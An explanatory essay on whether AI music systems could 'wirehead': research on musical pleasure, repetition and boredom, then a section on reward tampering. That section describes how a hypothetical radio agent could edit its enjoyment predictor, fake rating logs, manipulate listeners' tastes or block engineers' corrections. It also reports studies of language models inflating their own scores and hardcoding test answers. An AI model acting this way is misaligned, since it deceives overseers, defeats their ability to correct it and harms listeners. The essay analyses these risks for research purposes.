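The wider field doesn't yet support strong claims. Jin (2026), in *Artificial intelligence-generated and algorithmically personalized music interventions*, found 21 peer-reviewed studies of music that an algorithm had selected, altered or composed. Only eight had a comparison that could separate the algorithm's effect from that of hearing any music. All eight favoured the algorithm, but the median study had 22 participants, none blinded participants, and nobody has independently replicated a specific finding. Jin also notes that researchers reported changes in the brain most often, changes in behaviour less often and clinical benefit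 least often. A developer who tuned one of these systems on brain readings alone would be optimising the outcome that changes most easily.

### Digital drugs and whispering

A service that can only send sound to headphones can't give listeners levodopa, so it would need a sound that works like a drug. People already sell recordings that supposedly work this way.

Most of these "digital drugs" are binaural beats. When one ear hears a steady 400-hertz tone and the other a 410-hertz tone, the listener perceives a throb ten times a second that neither earphone produces. Sellers claim that the throb makes the brain's rhythms match its speed, which brings on sleep, calm or a high. Barratt and colleagues published an international drug survey of about 30,000 people in 2022, in which roughly 5 per cent had used binaural beats in the past year. Most of these users wanted to relax or fall asleep, and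 about 12 per cent of them wanted an effect like that of a drug.

In 2020, Orozco Perez, Dumas and Lehmann compared binaural beats with ordinary ones, in which the two tones mix before they reach the ear. Both produced brain activity at the frequency of the beat, but neither changed people's mood. Sound can therefore change a brain reading without making anyone feel better. Jin mentions a comparison of meditative binaural recordings with calm classical music, in which older listeners found the classical music the most comforting. Binaural beats look like a poor substitute for music, though a recording that people expect to relax them may still do so.

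ASMR (autonomous sensory meridian response) is a better candidate. Some people get a pleasant tingling that starts at the scalp when they hear whispering, tapping or the rustle of paper, or watch someone doing something slowly and carefully. Poerio and colleagues reported in 2018 that people who experience ASMR felt calmer while watching videos meant to produce it, and that their heart rates fell more than those of people who don't. Whispering has no melody or harmony, so the pleasure these people get from it doesn't depend on music.

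A system searching for maximal pleasure would not necessarily choose whispering, because ASMR works only for some people. ASMR also seems to be a different kind of pleasure from musical chills, which usually come with a faster heartbeat. A system might well settle on the sound of someone folding towels if it were rewarded for calm, but probably not if it were rewarded for chills. Much of ASMR's appeal may also come from the feeling that someone is paying close attention to the listener, which a recording of whispers can suggest but a hum cannot.

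### A volume control or a route around music

Suppose a listener's pleasure is

pleasure = g × M + d

where M is what the music contributes, g is how strongly the listener's reward system responds to it, and d is pleasure from anywhere else. Raising g works like a volume control. It does more for a favourite song than for a dull one, and nothing in silence. Raising d goes around the music, because it adds the same pleasure to a symphony, a scrambled symphony and an empty room.

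The naltrexone experiment allows a rough check, since it included music that other listeners had judged emotionally neutral. The drug cut pleasure in favourite music by about 9 per cent, or 0.55 points. If it lowered g, pleasure in the neutral music should have fallen in proportion, from 3.29 to about 3.00. If it lowered d, pleasure in the neutral music should also have fallen by 0.55 points, to 2.74. The actual figure was 2.92, slightly closer to the prediction for g, but the standard error of 0.38 is too large to distinguish the two.

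The magnetic experiments are also consistent with a change in g, if the pulses act on the link between hearing and reward. Musical structure contributes to M. *Brain networks underlying aesthetic appreciation* reports that disrupting a piece's order in time and its mix of frequencies made it less pleasant and reduced activity in the nucleus accumbens and other areas. To settle this, researchers would need to play scrambled music and silence to people who had taken levodopa or received magnetic stimulation.

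For now, the drug and magnetic studies are better explained by a volume control (g) on the pleasure music gives. ASMR is the clearest way to add pleasure without music (d), though a modest one. Either could let a system raise the hedonic signal without improving the music, so controlling g is enough for musical wireheading. The two differ in whether the system still gains from better music. When g is higher, each improvement in the music (M) adds more pleasure, so a system that controlled g would still gain by finding better songs. Raising d doesn't make better songs any less pleasant, but it can leave the system with nothing to gain from them. On a ten-point scale, a listener who gets 5 points from a song and another 5 from a current in the brain already gives the song full marks, so a better song can't raise the score.

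## Whether one best piece could exist

A system that can only output sound could also stop looking for better songs by finding the best piece there is and playing it for ever. That would make sense only if the piece kept pleasing people as much as it did at first.

### A mind without boredom

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, describes the extreme case in *Value is Fragile*. He imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom. It finds one highly optimised experience and replays it until the end of time. He thinks the lack of that one value would make this future close to worthless.

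The argument relies on the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. Trying something new may turn up something better, but it uses a turn that could have gone to the best thing found so far. Suppose a system plays a listener one piece at a time, and an untried piece is equally likely to give any amount of pleasure from 0 to 10. If the best piece so far gives 8, a new one gives 5 on average, so trying it loses 3 points on average. The new piece has a one-in-five chance of being better, by 1 point on average, so trying it adds an average of 0.2 points to each later play. It is therefore worth trying if more than 15 plays remain afterwards. Once the best piece gives 9.9, more than 9,800 plays must remain. A system with a limited number of plays will therefore eventually stop searching and repeat its favourite.

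Yudkowsky considers the objection that boredom must be universal, because a mind that didn't dislike repetition would fail to thrive. He answers that an efficient optimiser explores only as much as a calculation like this one justifies. Humans want a steady supply of novelty for its own sake only because evolution happened to make them that way.

The calculation assumes that a piece gives 9.9 points however often the listener hears it. Yudkowsky can assume this because the mind having the experience is one that doesn't get bored. With music, the listener is separate from the system and may tire of a song even if the system has no boredom. A system that maximises the listener's pleasure would then have to change the music.

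A reward model is more like Yudkowsky's mind. It stores no record of earlier clips, so a clip gets the same score the thousandth time as the first. The number of possible ten-second digital recordings is enormous but finite, so at least one must have the top score. A best piece therefore exists for the reward model, which helps explain why trained generators lose variety. Whether one exists for people depends on how they respond to repetition.

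### Hearing the same music again

People tend to like things more after a few encounters, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. Berlyne explained it by two opposing processes. Listeners get used to a new piece and notice more in it, but they also gradually get bored with it. Liking should therefore rise and then fall, in an inverted U.

Chmiel and Schubert's review, *Back to the inverted-U for music preference* (2017), treated studies that found only a steady rise or only a steady fall in preference as compatible with an inverted U. A system that had to choose one piece for ever would need to distinguish between the two, because a steady rise favours repetition and a steady fall rules it out.

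Madison and Schiölde (2017), in *Repeated Listening Increases the Liking for Music Regardless of Its Complexity*, designed an experiment in which any fall in liking with repetition would be likely to appear. Fifteen adults heard 40 instrumental excerpts, each about a minute long, about once a day for four weeks. They rated each excerpt on the 1st, 10th, 19th and 28th hearings. Professional musicians had already rated the excerpts for complexity. Liking rose at every level of complexity, although the researchers had expected listeners to tire of the simple excerpts. Four people's liking declined slightly towards the end, almost entirely for the simpler music, but none of these declines was statistically significant.

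Madison and Schiölde think liking fell in earlier experiments mainly because these used artificial tunes or repeated the music several times in one sitting. Gold's listeners, who liked melodies less after seven hearings, heard single lines on a synthesised flute. Attention may also matter. Madison and Schiölde cite an experiment by Szpunar and colleagues in which liking rose over 32 presentations when the music played in the background, but had fallen after 32 when people concentrated on it.

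Their experiment has limits. Twenty-eight hearings of a one-minute excerpt add up to about half an hour, which is very little evidence about playing something for ever. The participants were also interested enough in music to listen for 40 minutes a day, and the excerpts came from the researchers' record collections.

Hearing a piece repeatedly doesn't always make people like it more. Chmiel and Schubert, in *Emptying rooms*, point to a few studies of extreme music in which ratings stayed near the bottom of the scale despite repeated exposure. *The Behavioural Economics of Music*, a review, describes an experiment in which repetition made people like emotionally positive music more and emotionally negative music less.

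### Streaming logs

Streaming services can observe many more people, in their ordinary lives. Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin (2022), in *Discovery Dynamics*, studied 125,000 users of the streaming service Deezer who had started at least one track from seven new albums 40 times within two months. If a user let a track play for 30 seconds, the researchers took that as a sign of interest. They fitted this curve:

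chance of listening = Φ(0.7952 + 0.0048x − 0.0002x²)

Here x is the number of exposures and Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. The curve peaks at the 12th exposure. With these rounded coefficients, the chance rises from about 79 per cent at the second exposure to 79.5 per cent at the peak, then falls to 75 per cent at the 40th. The fall is gentle, but the data leave out everyone who got bored early and never reached 40 exposures. The chance declined from the start for 30 classic rock albums that most users probably knew already.

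The same group found an inverted U again in *Ex2Vec* (Sguerra, Tran and Hennequin, 2023), but interest only fell among people who heard a new track 16 times or fewer. The newest of these analyses, *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (Sguerra, Hennequin and colleagues, 2025), used about 11 million plays and skips by 40,600 users. The tendency to keep listening peaked at around ten plays. It was also high when people replayed a track immediately or came back to it after 24 hours, so the timing of repeats matters as well as their number.

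These logs record skips, which are a proxy for enjoyment and may reflect wanting more than liking. The 2025 analysis also excluded the 1 per cent of cases in which someone repeated a track more than 57 times, and those listeners come closest to being satisfied with a single piece.

### One song, hundreds of times

Frederick Conrad's group at the University of Michigan looked for such listeners. In 2013 it asked 204 people about the song they were "listening to most often these days". They reported playing it more than 300 times on average, according to the World Economic Forum's *Why you never get sick of listening to your favourite song* (2018), and 60 per cent played it several times in a row. Bittersweet songs had the highest average, at 790 plays, compared with 515 for calm songs and 175 for happy ones, according to Fradera's *Psychologists have explored why we sometimes like listening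 to the same song* (2018).

In *Extreme re-listening*, Conrad and colleagues conclude that people's affection for songs they choose to replay appears not to fade, unlike their affection for hits they can't avoid. The survey can't fully establish this, because it asked about each person's current favourite, and anyone who had tired of a song after 300 plays would have named a different one.

These listeners also decided when to hear the song and could play other music in between. A system that played it for ever would remove both freedoms. In ordinary listening, people mostly choose music they already know, but they choose it from a collection. In *Transformers Meet ACT-R* (2024), songs that users had played before made up 89 per cent of the songs in a set of Deezer listening sessions, and 72 per cent in a set from the music site Last.fm.

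### Differences between listeners

Even if one person could be happy with one piece forever, other people would need different pieces. Only 11 songs in the Michigan survey were chosen by more than one person. In Madison and Schiölde's experiment, the best predictor of liking a piece was having listened to similar music before. This suggests that the best piece for people raised in one musical tradition would often be a poor choice for people raised in another, although the experiment didn't compare cultures.

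People also differ in how much pleasure they get from music and in how they get it. The Barcelona Music Reward Questionnaire measures these differences by how far people agree with statements about their musical lives. It originally covered five areas: seeking out music, feeling emotion from it, using it to regulate mood, enjoying it with others, and wanting to move to it. An extended version adds absorption, or how deeply someone becomes immersed in music. Someone who loves dancing and someone who listens alone for comfort could have the same total score, but a single piece would be unlikely to suit both.

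Carraturo, Ferreri and colleagues (2025), in *The Italian version of the extended Barcelona Music Reward Questionnaire (eBMRQ)*, gave the questionnaire to 1,012 people in Italy. Women scored higher than men overall, musicians and amateurs scored higher than non-musicians, and scores fell with age. The age difference is hard to interpret because the younger participants were mostly students in Bari, while the older ones had mostly come to a concert and lecture in Milan.

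People with musical anhedonia are at the far end of the range. They get little or no pleasure from music, although they enjoy other things normally. A system limited to sound might give them more pleasure with a comedy recording than with any piece of music.

### Reward for learning

Boredom would be easier to plan for if we knew what causes it. Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, offers a theory that is precise enough to build into a machine. An observer stores everything it has perceived and keeps looking for shorter ways to describe it. Its reward is the number of bits it saves when its description improves:

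reward = C(old model, history) − C(new model, history)

C is the number of bits a model needs to describe everything perceived so far, called the history. Both models have to describe the same history, including the newest sounds. Otherwise the reward would depend partly on how much sound had arrived, instead of only on how much the observer had learned.

Suppose a melody has 32 notes, each one of eight possible pitches. A listener who has noticed no pattern needs 3 bits per note, or 96 bits. At the end, the listener realises that the melody is a four-note figure played eight times. Describing the figure takes 12 bits, and we can allow 4 more for the number of repeats. This shortens the description from 96 bits to 16, so the reward is 80.

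When the melody plays again, the listener needs perhaps one extra bit to record "same again". The old and new models both need 17 bits, so the reward is zero. Random notes never produce a reward, because they contain no pattern that would shorten their description.

| What the listener hears | Bits before learning | Bits after learning | Reward for progress | Reward for prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
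| The melody | 96 | 16 | 80 | 96 |
| The same melody again | 17 | 17 | 0 | 1 |
| 32 random notes instead | 96 | 96 | 0 | 96 |
| 32 more random notes | 192 | 192 | 0 | 96 |

The last column shows a simpler scheme that Schmidhuber used in 1990, which rewarded a system for errors in its predictions. The figures measure error as surprise in bits. Schmidhuber had assumed, optimistically, that a system would learn from its errors, but random notes can't be predicted, so they keep producing errors and reward. By 1991 he had replaced this scheme with a reward for improvement in the predictor. A music system rewarded for surprising people could have the same problem and broadcast static.

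What a listener can learn matters as much as the structure of the sound. Schmidhuber gives the digits of π as an example. A short program can generate them all, but they look random to anyone who relies on statistical patterns. A melody that turned each digit into a note would bore nearly everyone, even though it has a very simple explanation. Schmidhuber thinks that, for a similar reason, people who know the principles of Schoenberg's twelve-tone music tend to enjoy it more.

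If pleasure came only from compression progress, no finite piece could please anyone forever. The total reward from the melody can't exceed the 96 bits it first took to describe it, however often it plays. An endless composition could keep giving pleasure, but only by introducing new patterns for the listener to learn, so it would have to vary as much as a series of separate pieces.

The evidence that human listeners work this way is mixed. Gold and colleagues found that activity in the striatum depended on the combination of uncertainty and surprise, and they take this as support for the striatum's role in the pleasure of learning about music. Madison and Schiölde's result fits less well. On this account, listeners should have learned the simple excerpts first and then lost interest in them, but their liking for simple music rose as much as their liking for complex music.

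Schmidhuber sets aside other sources of pleasure, such as a song reminding someone of their first kiss. These may be why a listener plays a favourite song 790 times. Fradera compares such a song to a mood-regulating drug, whose reliable effect can matter more than novelty.

### A programme instead of a piece

For most listeners, the pleasure a piece gives depends on what they have heard recently, so a system that maximised their pleasure over time would need a programme of pieces. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best piece gives 10 points when fresh and twenty others give 9. Each play lowers a piece's appeal by 2 points, and the piece regains 0.1 points whenever something else plays. If the system plays only the best piece, the listener gets 10 points, then 8, 6, 4, 2 and finally nothing. If it rotates through all 21 pieces, the best one takes up less than 5 per cent of the programme,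 but every piece recovers fully before its next turn and the average stays at about 9.05.

A system could avoid this need for variety if its score didn't account for boredom. It might measure only first hearings, for example, or play the same piece to a new audience every day. It could also change the listener, either by stimulating the brain to keep pleasure high regardless of the music or by erasing the memory of each hearing. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a mind feels that it is having incredibly novel experiences when it isn't. Such a listener could hear one song for ever and find it new every time.

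The LessWrong post *against against boredom* objects that switching boredom off would improve people's feelings but not their wellbeing, and that it is unnecessary because a world can have plenty of interesting things in it. A hedonist would reject the distinction between feelings and wellbeing, but could still prefer variety if altering the listener carries risks. A system that maximised pleasure alone would choose between removing boredom and providing variety by how much pleasure each produced. If it could remove boredom easily and safely, it would have no reason to write a second piece.

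## Whether a music system would tamper with its own score

A system that could change the score it receives would have no reason to write even one piece, because it could give itself the maximum score whatever it played, or if it played nothing. AI researchers usually mean this kind of tampering by "wireheading". The piano generator could output only notes, so it could exploit its predictor's errors but could not tamper with the score directly.

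Suppose instead that a radio service lets an AI agent pick or generate its songs and run code on its computers. Listeners' ratings and skips go into a log, an enjoyment predictor turns the log into a reward, and the agent tries to maximise that reward. The agent could edit the predictor, write fake ratings into the log, or change its listeners until they enjoy whatever is easiest to supply. Researchers have analysed these possibilities for agents in general but not for music, so applying their results to a radio agent is an extrapolation.

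### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, imagined a device that sits between an agent and the world. The agent can program this "delusion box" to replace whatever the world sends with anything it likes:

what the agent observes = d(what the world sends)

The agent chooses the function d. If d changes nothing, the agent sees the world as it is. For the radio agent, the box would be a program that rewrites the log before anything else reads it.

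Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of agent would use a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent alter its own observations. A reinforcement learner would, because it could set its reward permanently to the maximum. So would an agent with a goal such as getting a song to number one, once faking a chart took fewer steps than topping the real one. An agent rewarded for predicting its next observation would feed itself something predictable, since real listeners would sometimes surprise it. An agent that tries to learn as much as possible about its environment would mostly leave the box alone, because it gains nothing from data it has made up.

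The reinforcement learner doesn't need to be certain that the box exists. It will start using it, at the latest, when its confidence passes

1 / (2 − r)

where r is the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects from going without. A radio agent that averages 0.5 would switch by the time it was 67 per cent sure, and one that averages 0.9 by the time it was 91 per cent sure. Better programming delays the switch, but a fake log always pays 1, so it can't prevent it.

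The agent that resists the box looks for the observations it is least able to predict. If it ran a radio station, it would play songs whose reception it couldn't guess, whether or not anybody liked them.

Ring and Orseau then let the environment rewrite the agent's program, so a deluded agent could lose the program that earns its reward. In a simplified case where the only possible replacement program earns no reward, the reinforcement learner's best strategy is the same as that of an agent that aims only to keep its program intact. A radio agent in this position would already have perfect ratings, so it would have reason to play good music only if bad music might make the engineers suspicious enough to change its program.

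These agents are mathematical ideals with unlimited computation, and Ring and Orseau assume they have explored enough to discover the box. The argument therefore shows what a perfect reward maximiser would do, but not whether training produces one.

### Editing the predictor

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of tampering, which need different remedies. An agent can tamper with the reward function, which for the radio agent is the enjoyment predictor, or with the information that the reward function receives.

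In their toy example of the first kind, an agent is meant to push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. It can also step on tiles that change how many points each object earns. An ordinary reinforcement learner uses the tiles to make rocks earn points too, then pushes both into the goal area.

The remedy is to make the agent judge every plan by the reward function it has now. Everitt and colleagues think Schmidhuber, whose compression theory of curiosity came up in connection with boredom, may have been the first to propose it. In symbols, an ordinary agent maximises the first of these sums and the altered agent the second:

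ordinary: Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ)

altered: Σ R(Sₜ; Θ_now)

Sₜ is the state of the world at step t, and Θ is the settings of the reward function. The first sum scores each step with the predictor in use at that step. The second scores every step with today's predictor, so an agent can't gain by later installing one that gives higher scores.

Suppose the radio agent has ten turns left, and a good song scores 7. Editing the predictor takes one turn, which scores nothing, and makes every later sound score 10. After the edit, the agent would have no reason to prefer songs to white noise, which the unedited predictor scores at 2.

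| Plan | Ordinary agent | Altered agent that foresees its later behaviour | Altered agent that doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play ten good songs | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Edit the predictor, then play nine sounds | 90 | 18 | 63 |

The ordinary agent edits the predictor. An altered agent that foresees its later behaviour expects an edit to lead to nine turns of white noise, so it leaves the predictor alone. The last agent plans as if it will keep choosing songs by its current standards, so it expects an edit only to waste a turn.

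The two altered agents respond differently to corrections. Suppose engineers notice that the predictor overrates reverberation and prepare a better one. An agent that foresees its later behaviour predicts that the update would lead it to choose drier songs, which the current predictor scores lower, so it has an incentive to block the update. An agent that ignores how the update would change its later behaviour has no such incentive. Everitt and colleagues say the choice between the two depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. A predictor of musical enjoyment will contain mistakes, so letting people change it seems the safer choice.

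The remedy depends on assumptions that might not hold for a real service. One is that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If the service published its predicted scores and musicians wrote songs to suit them, the agent could gain by editing the predictor to change what musicians wrote. The agent that foresees its later behaviour might also tamper just to learn from how the engineers react.

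Everitt and colleagues also stress that preventing tampering doesn't make the reward function a good one. An agent that optimises the current predictor's score will still exploit the predictor's errors, so the remedy would not have kept the piano generator's clips from becoming more alike.

### Faking the ratings

Even if plans are judged by the current predictor, the agent can still feed it false data. If the log contains a million invented five-star ratings, an unaltered predictor will give that log a high score.

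Everitt and colleagues point out that if an agent and its reward function see the same data, tampering with that data may spoil information the agent needs. A radio agent that fills its only log with invented praise no longer has a record of what its listeners like. But it could keep a separate, accurate copy, and if invented praise is enough for a perfect score, it no longer needs accurate data.

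One remedy is to reward the agent according to its whole history of actions and observations, including any command that created a fake listener. Everitt and colleagues prove that a suitable reward function exists whenever some fixed strategy reliably does the task. The function in their proof rewards only that strategy, which makes it useless in practice because anyone who could write it could program the strategy directly.

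Bill Hibbard suggested rewarding an agent for what it believes about the world instead of for what its sensors report. An agent that invents a thousand ratings knows that no listener gave them, so its estimate of how much people are enjoying themselves stays the same, and so does its reward. Hibbard concedes in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* that this requires an accurate model of the world, but replies that an agent without one will fail in simpler and more urgent ways, as a person would who mistook a pistol for a hair dryer.

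The reply works less well for music. According to Everitt and colleagues, an agent that learns by predicting its observations has reason to form beliefs about something only if future observations could reveal it. Ratings and skips reveal enjoyment imperfectly. The radio agent might predict them very well from beliefs about who is near the skip button and who rates everything highly, without forming a clear belief about enjoyment. The reward function would also have to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. If it treated "won't skip" as "is enjoying this", the agent could stop faking ratings and still earn the most reward by playing a song while everyone is out of the room.

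### Shifting listeners' tastes

The radio agent could also raise its score by changing its listeners' tastes, without touching the predictor or the log. Suppose a varied programme scores 7 points a song. The agent could accept 4 points a song for 20 songs while listeners get used to a simple drone, which would then score 9. It would lose 60 points during those 20 songs and gain 2 points a song afterwards, so it would recover the loss after 30 more songs. An agent that plans a year ahead has a reason to do this, but one whose reward depends only on the next song does not.

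Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis, credited to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, that social media algorithms influence users' emotions to get more likes. They say that if this is true, and if the algorithms are meant to serve useful content, then present-day systems already tamper with their reward. A music recommender that shifted listeners' tastes to get better ratings would be a close parallel.

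Whether this is tampering depends on what the ratings are for. Armstrong (2019), in *Defining AI wireheading*, proposes that an agent wireheads when it manipulates a narrow channel for measuring its intended goal instead of pursuing that goal, so that the channel no longer measures it. If an AI's task is to raise air pressure, setting all the world's barometers to read high is wireheading, and so is building a small pressurised dome around each one. Filling the whole atmosphere with carbon dioxide would be a disaster, but Armstrong doesn't think it is clearly wireheading, because the pressure really would rise, and it would rise everywhere the goal covers.

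Editing the predictor and faking the log both fit this definition, because the predictor and the log are tiny compared with the enjoyment of a whole audience. Taste-shifting may or may not fit, depending on whose tastes change. Suppose the service measures enjoyment through a panel of 50 raters. If the agent trains those 50 people to love its drone while everyone else still hates it, the case matches the dome around the barometer. If it trains the whole audience, the case is closer to the carbon dioxide example, because the listeners really enjoy the drone. Armstrong accepts that there is no sharp boundary between such cases, just as there would be none if the domes grew until they merged.

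Readers of the post disagreed about this too. One said that tampering with the preferences of a user who gives feedback is a kind of reward tampering. Another wrote that deliberately acquiring a taste changes how experience turns into reward, and classed this as a Goodhart problem (a failure caused by pursuing a measure instead of the goal), not as wireheading.

Tampering is hard to identify here because a listener's taste both measures the music and is part of what the music is supposed to satisfy. Broadcasters have always changed tastes, if only because people tend to like songs more after a few hearings. Most people would praise a station that played unfamiliar jazz until its listeners loved it. To call the drone tampering and the jazz education, we need to decide which tastes should count, and we can't determine that from the ratings.

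Everitt and colleagues discuss a method in which the agent estimates the reward function that people would have given it if it had followed some harmless fixed policy, then maximises that. For the radio agent, the policy might be to play songs at random from the whole catalogue, and the agent would serve the tastes its listeners would then have developed. It would get no reward for training people to love a drone. But it would also get no reward if listeners came to love jazz only because it introduced them to it. Everitt and colleagues note the general drawback that such an agent may ignore a real change of mind that would not have happened under the harmless policy.

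### Whether training creates a desire for reward

All these schemes assume an agent that pursues its reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that an advanced agent would have reason to do so even if its designers meant the reward only as a message. Their idealised agent must work out its goal from what it observes. When people send a large reward to show that they are satisfied, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them.

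The radio agent could theorise that its goal is listeners' enjoyment, or that its goal is a high number in the reward channel. Both theories predict the same rewards as long as the channel works properly, so if the agent initially assigns the first theory 100 times the probability of the second, that ratio will be the same after a million songs. To test which is right, the agent would have to raise the number without pleasing anyone. The number would then go up, as the second theory predicts, and no observation could show that a high number was not the goal all along. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the agent has an incentive to take control of its own reward.

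In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the alignment researcher Alex Turner (2022) disputes the assumption that trained systems pursue reward. Turner defines a reward optimiser as an agent that would reliably choose to get reward without doing the task over doing the task unrewarded. The radio agent would fit this definition if it preferred a log full of invented praise to an enthralled audience whose praise was never logged. Turner argues that reinforcement learning need not produce such an agent, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. The system may come to value things that accompanied reward in training, such as pleasing people, without valuing the reward itself.

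The piano generator illustrates the mechanism, since it never observed the scores that a separate program used to adjust it. This kind of training can reinforce only what a system has already tried. The generator produced 12,800 pieces, in 200 rounds of 64 clips. If a similar system had access to its score and tried to edit it once in a million pieces, the chance of even one edit in 12,800 pieces would be about 1.3 per cent, so training would probably have no edit to reinforce.

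The two sides start from different assumptions:

| | Cohen and colleagues | Turner |
|---|---|---|
| What reward is to the agent | Evidence about its goal | A signal that changes its habits |
| How the agent chooses | It plans towards the goal it has inferred | It acts on what training has strengthened |
| Whether it must have tampered before | No, it can foresee the benefit | Usually, or training has nothing to strengthen |
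| Which systems the argument covers | An idealised advanced agent | Systems trained by methods like the piano generator's |

Turner later added a note restricting the essay to "model-free policy gradient" methods, which adjust a system's behaviour directly instead of having it learn a model of the world and search for the best plan. According to the forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target*, Gwern Branwen, who trained the folk tune generator, argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. A planner that predicts the reward of each possible action would be the clearest case, because it could predict that editing the log would increase its reward without ever having tried it.

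Before reinforcement learning begins, language models have been trained on text about reward and about AI systems that cheat to get it. Reinforcement learning could therefore strengthen thoughts about reward that are already there. Partly for this reason, Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

The disagreement matters most for music systems that can plan and have access to their own scoring, such as an agent built on a language model with a password to the ratings database. On either view, a generator that only writes notes would not tamper with its score.

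Cohen and colleagues discuss several ways to remove the incentive to tamper, though they have concerns about all of them. These include myopia, which gives the agent no stake in later rewards, and imitation learning, which trains it to copy people instead of maximising a score. Music generators already use weak versions of both, since most receive their reward one clip at a time and many incur a KL penalty for drifting from a model that imitates existing music. A system can make good songs with both precautions in place, but a service that wanted its agent to keep subscribers for years would be tempted to give up myopia.

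### Models that mark their own work

Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, tested a simple form of tampering on two small language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, did single-digit arithmetic, and summarised news articles in a sentence. Training lasted 500 rounds. In one version, the model marked its own answer between 0 and 1, and that mark became its reward. In a second, it marked itself the same way, but an outside measure of accuracy set the reward. In a third, it didn't mark itself.

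If a model would earn at most r < 1 under accurate scoring, it gains at least 1 − r each time it gives itself a score of 1 instead. A model whose summaries deserve 0.2 gains 0.8 by doing this.

When Llama's own marks determined its reward for summaries, the reward rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed at about 0.05. A separately trained copy with outside marking had an accuracy of about 0.20. The marks the models gave themselves exceeded their accuracy by about 0.92 for summaries but only 0.20 for film reviews, where an answer is plainly right or wrong. Africa and Ting suggest that open-ended tasks make inflated marks more attractive because honest work is less certain to be rewarded.

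More than half of the 0.92 gap could be ordinary overconfidence, because models still overrated their summaries by about 0.55 when the marks had no effect on reward. Africa and Ting also measured accuracy by how many words a summary shared with a reference version, so a model that gave 0.8 to a good summary with different wording would seem to be inflating its mark. The difference in accuracy between the copy marked from outside (0.20) and the one that set its own reward (0.05) is better evidence of harm, because the same measure applies to both.

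The result doesn't settle the dispute between Cohen and Turner. The mark was part of the model's normal output, so training could strengthen a habit of writing high numbers even if the model had no representation of what the numbers did. Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 at arithmetic while inflating its marks, which is consistent with a habit learned alongside the task.

Models have tampered less often when doing so takes an extra step. Researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks that rewarded worse and worse behaviour, to see whether it would go on to rewrite its own reward function. It did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials. Language models much more often exploit the task itself, which is called reward hacking. For instance, a model may write the expected answers to a test into a program that should calculate them. The accompanist's two chords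 are another example.

None of these experiments had a model score its own music. But judging a song is at least as open-ended as judging a summary, so a developer who trained one model both to write songs and to score them should expect generous scores. Africa and Ting found that models inflated their scores less when those scores no longer determined their reward, but on summaries more than half of the inflation remained. They warn that a more capable model might still inflate its scores if it realised that people used them to decide whether to release it.

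### Bots in place of listeners

People have already corrupted listening data on a large scale. In September 2024, the US Department of Justice charged North Carolina musician Michael Smith with fraud for using automated accounts to stream AI-generated songs. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), Smith had as many as 10,000 fake accounts at times. He bought family plans because they cost less per user, and paid for them with debit cards in invented names.

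Smith worked out the proceeds in an email to himself in October 2017. He had 52 cloud computing accounts, each running 20 fake listeners, and each listener could play about 636 songs a day:

52 × 20 × 636 = 661,440 plays a day

At half a cent a play, that came to $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. In February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019.

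The money came from other musicians. Streaming services put a share of their revenue into a pool and divide it according to plays. If a pool of $500,000 covers 100 million real plays, each earns half a cent. Adding 25 million fake plays cuts the rate to 0.4 cents and sends $100,000 to the person who faked them. *Music industry welcomes eighteen month prison sentence for streaming fraudster* (Cooke, 2026) reports that Smith's lawyers argued the scheme hardly affected other artists, which prosecutors disputed.

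Smith pleaded guilty in March 2026 to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud. The indictment had alleged more than $10 million in royalties, but he agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Curcio, 2026, *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case*). On 6 October 2026 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison (US Department of Justice, 2026, *North Carolina Man Sentenced To 18 Months In Prison*), though prosecutors had wanted nearly four years. Cooke calls Smith's conviction the first of a streaming fraudster in the United States.

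In Everitt and colleagues' terms, this was input tampering. The services' formula for dividing royalties worked as designed, but it received a false record of what people had heard. Smith did the tampering with help from other people. The AI only made the songs, and the bots played what he had programmed them to play. The case shows that someone can fake listening for years and profit from it, but it provides no evidence that an AI system would try. It also suggests that a recommender trained on those play counts might learn from billions of fake plays that people enjoyed artists such as "Calm Baseball" and "Calorie Event".

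Smith needed the songs mainly to avoid detection. A billion plays of one track would have alerted the services, but spread over 50,000 tracks they come to only 20,000 each. "If we get too many streams on one song it comes down," he wrote in 2019. His supplier, the head of an AI music company, sent him thousands of tracks a week and told him that "this is not 'music,' it's 'instant music'". By August 2020 the supplier said the songs were 10 to 20 times better and could now include singing. The bots would have played the old songs just as often, but according to the indictment, the improvement made the scheme harder to detect.
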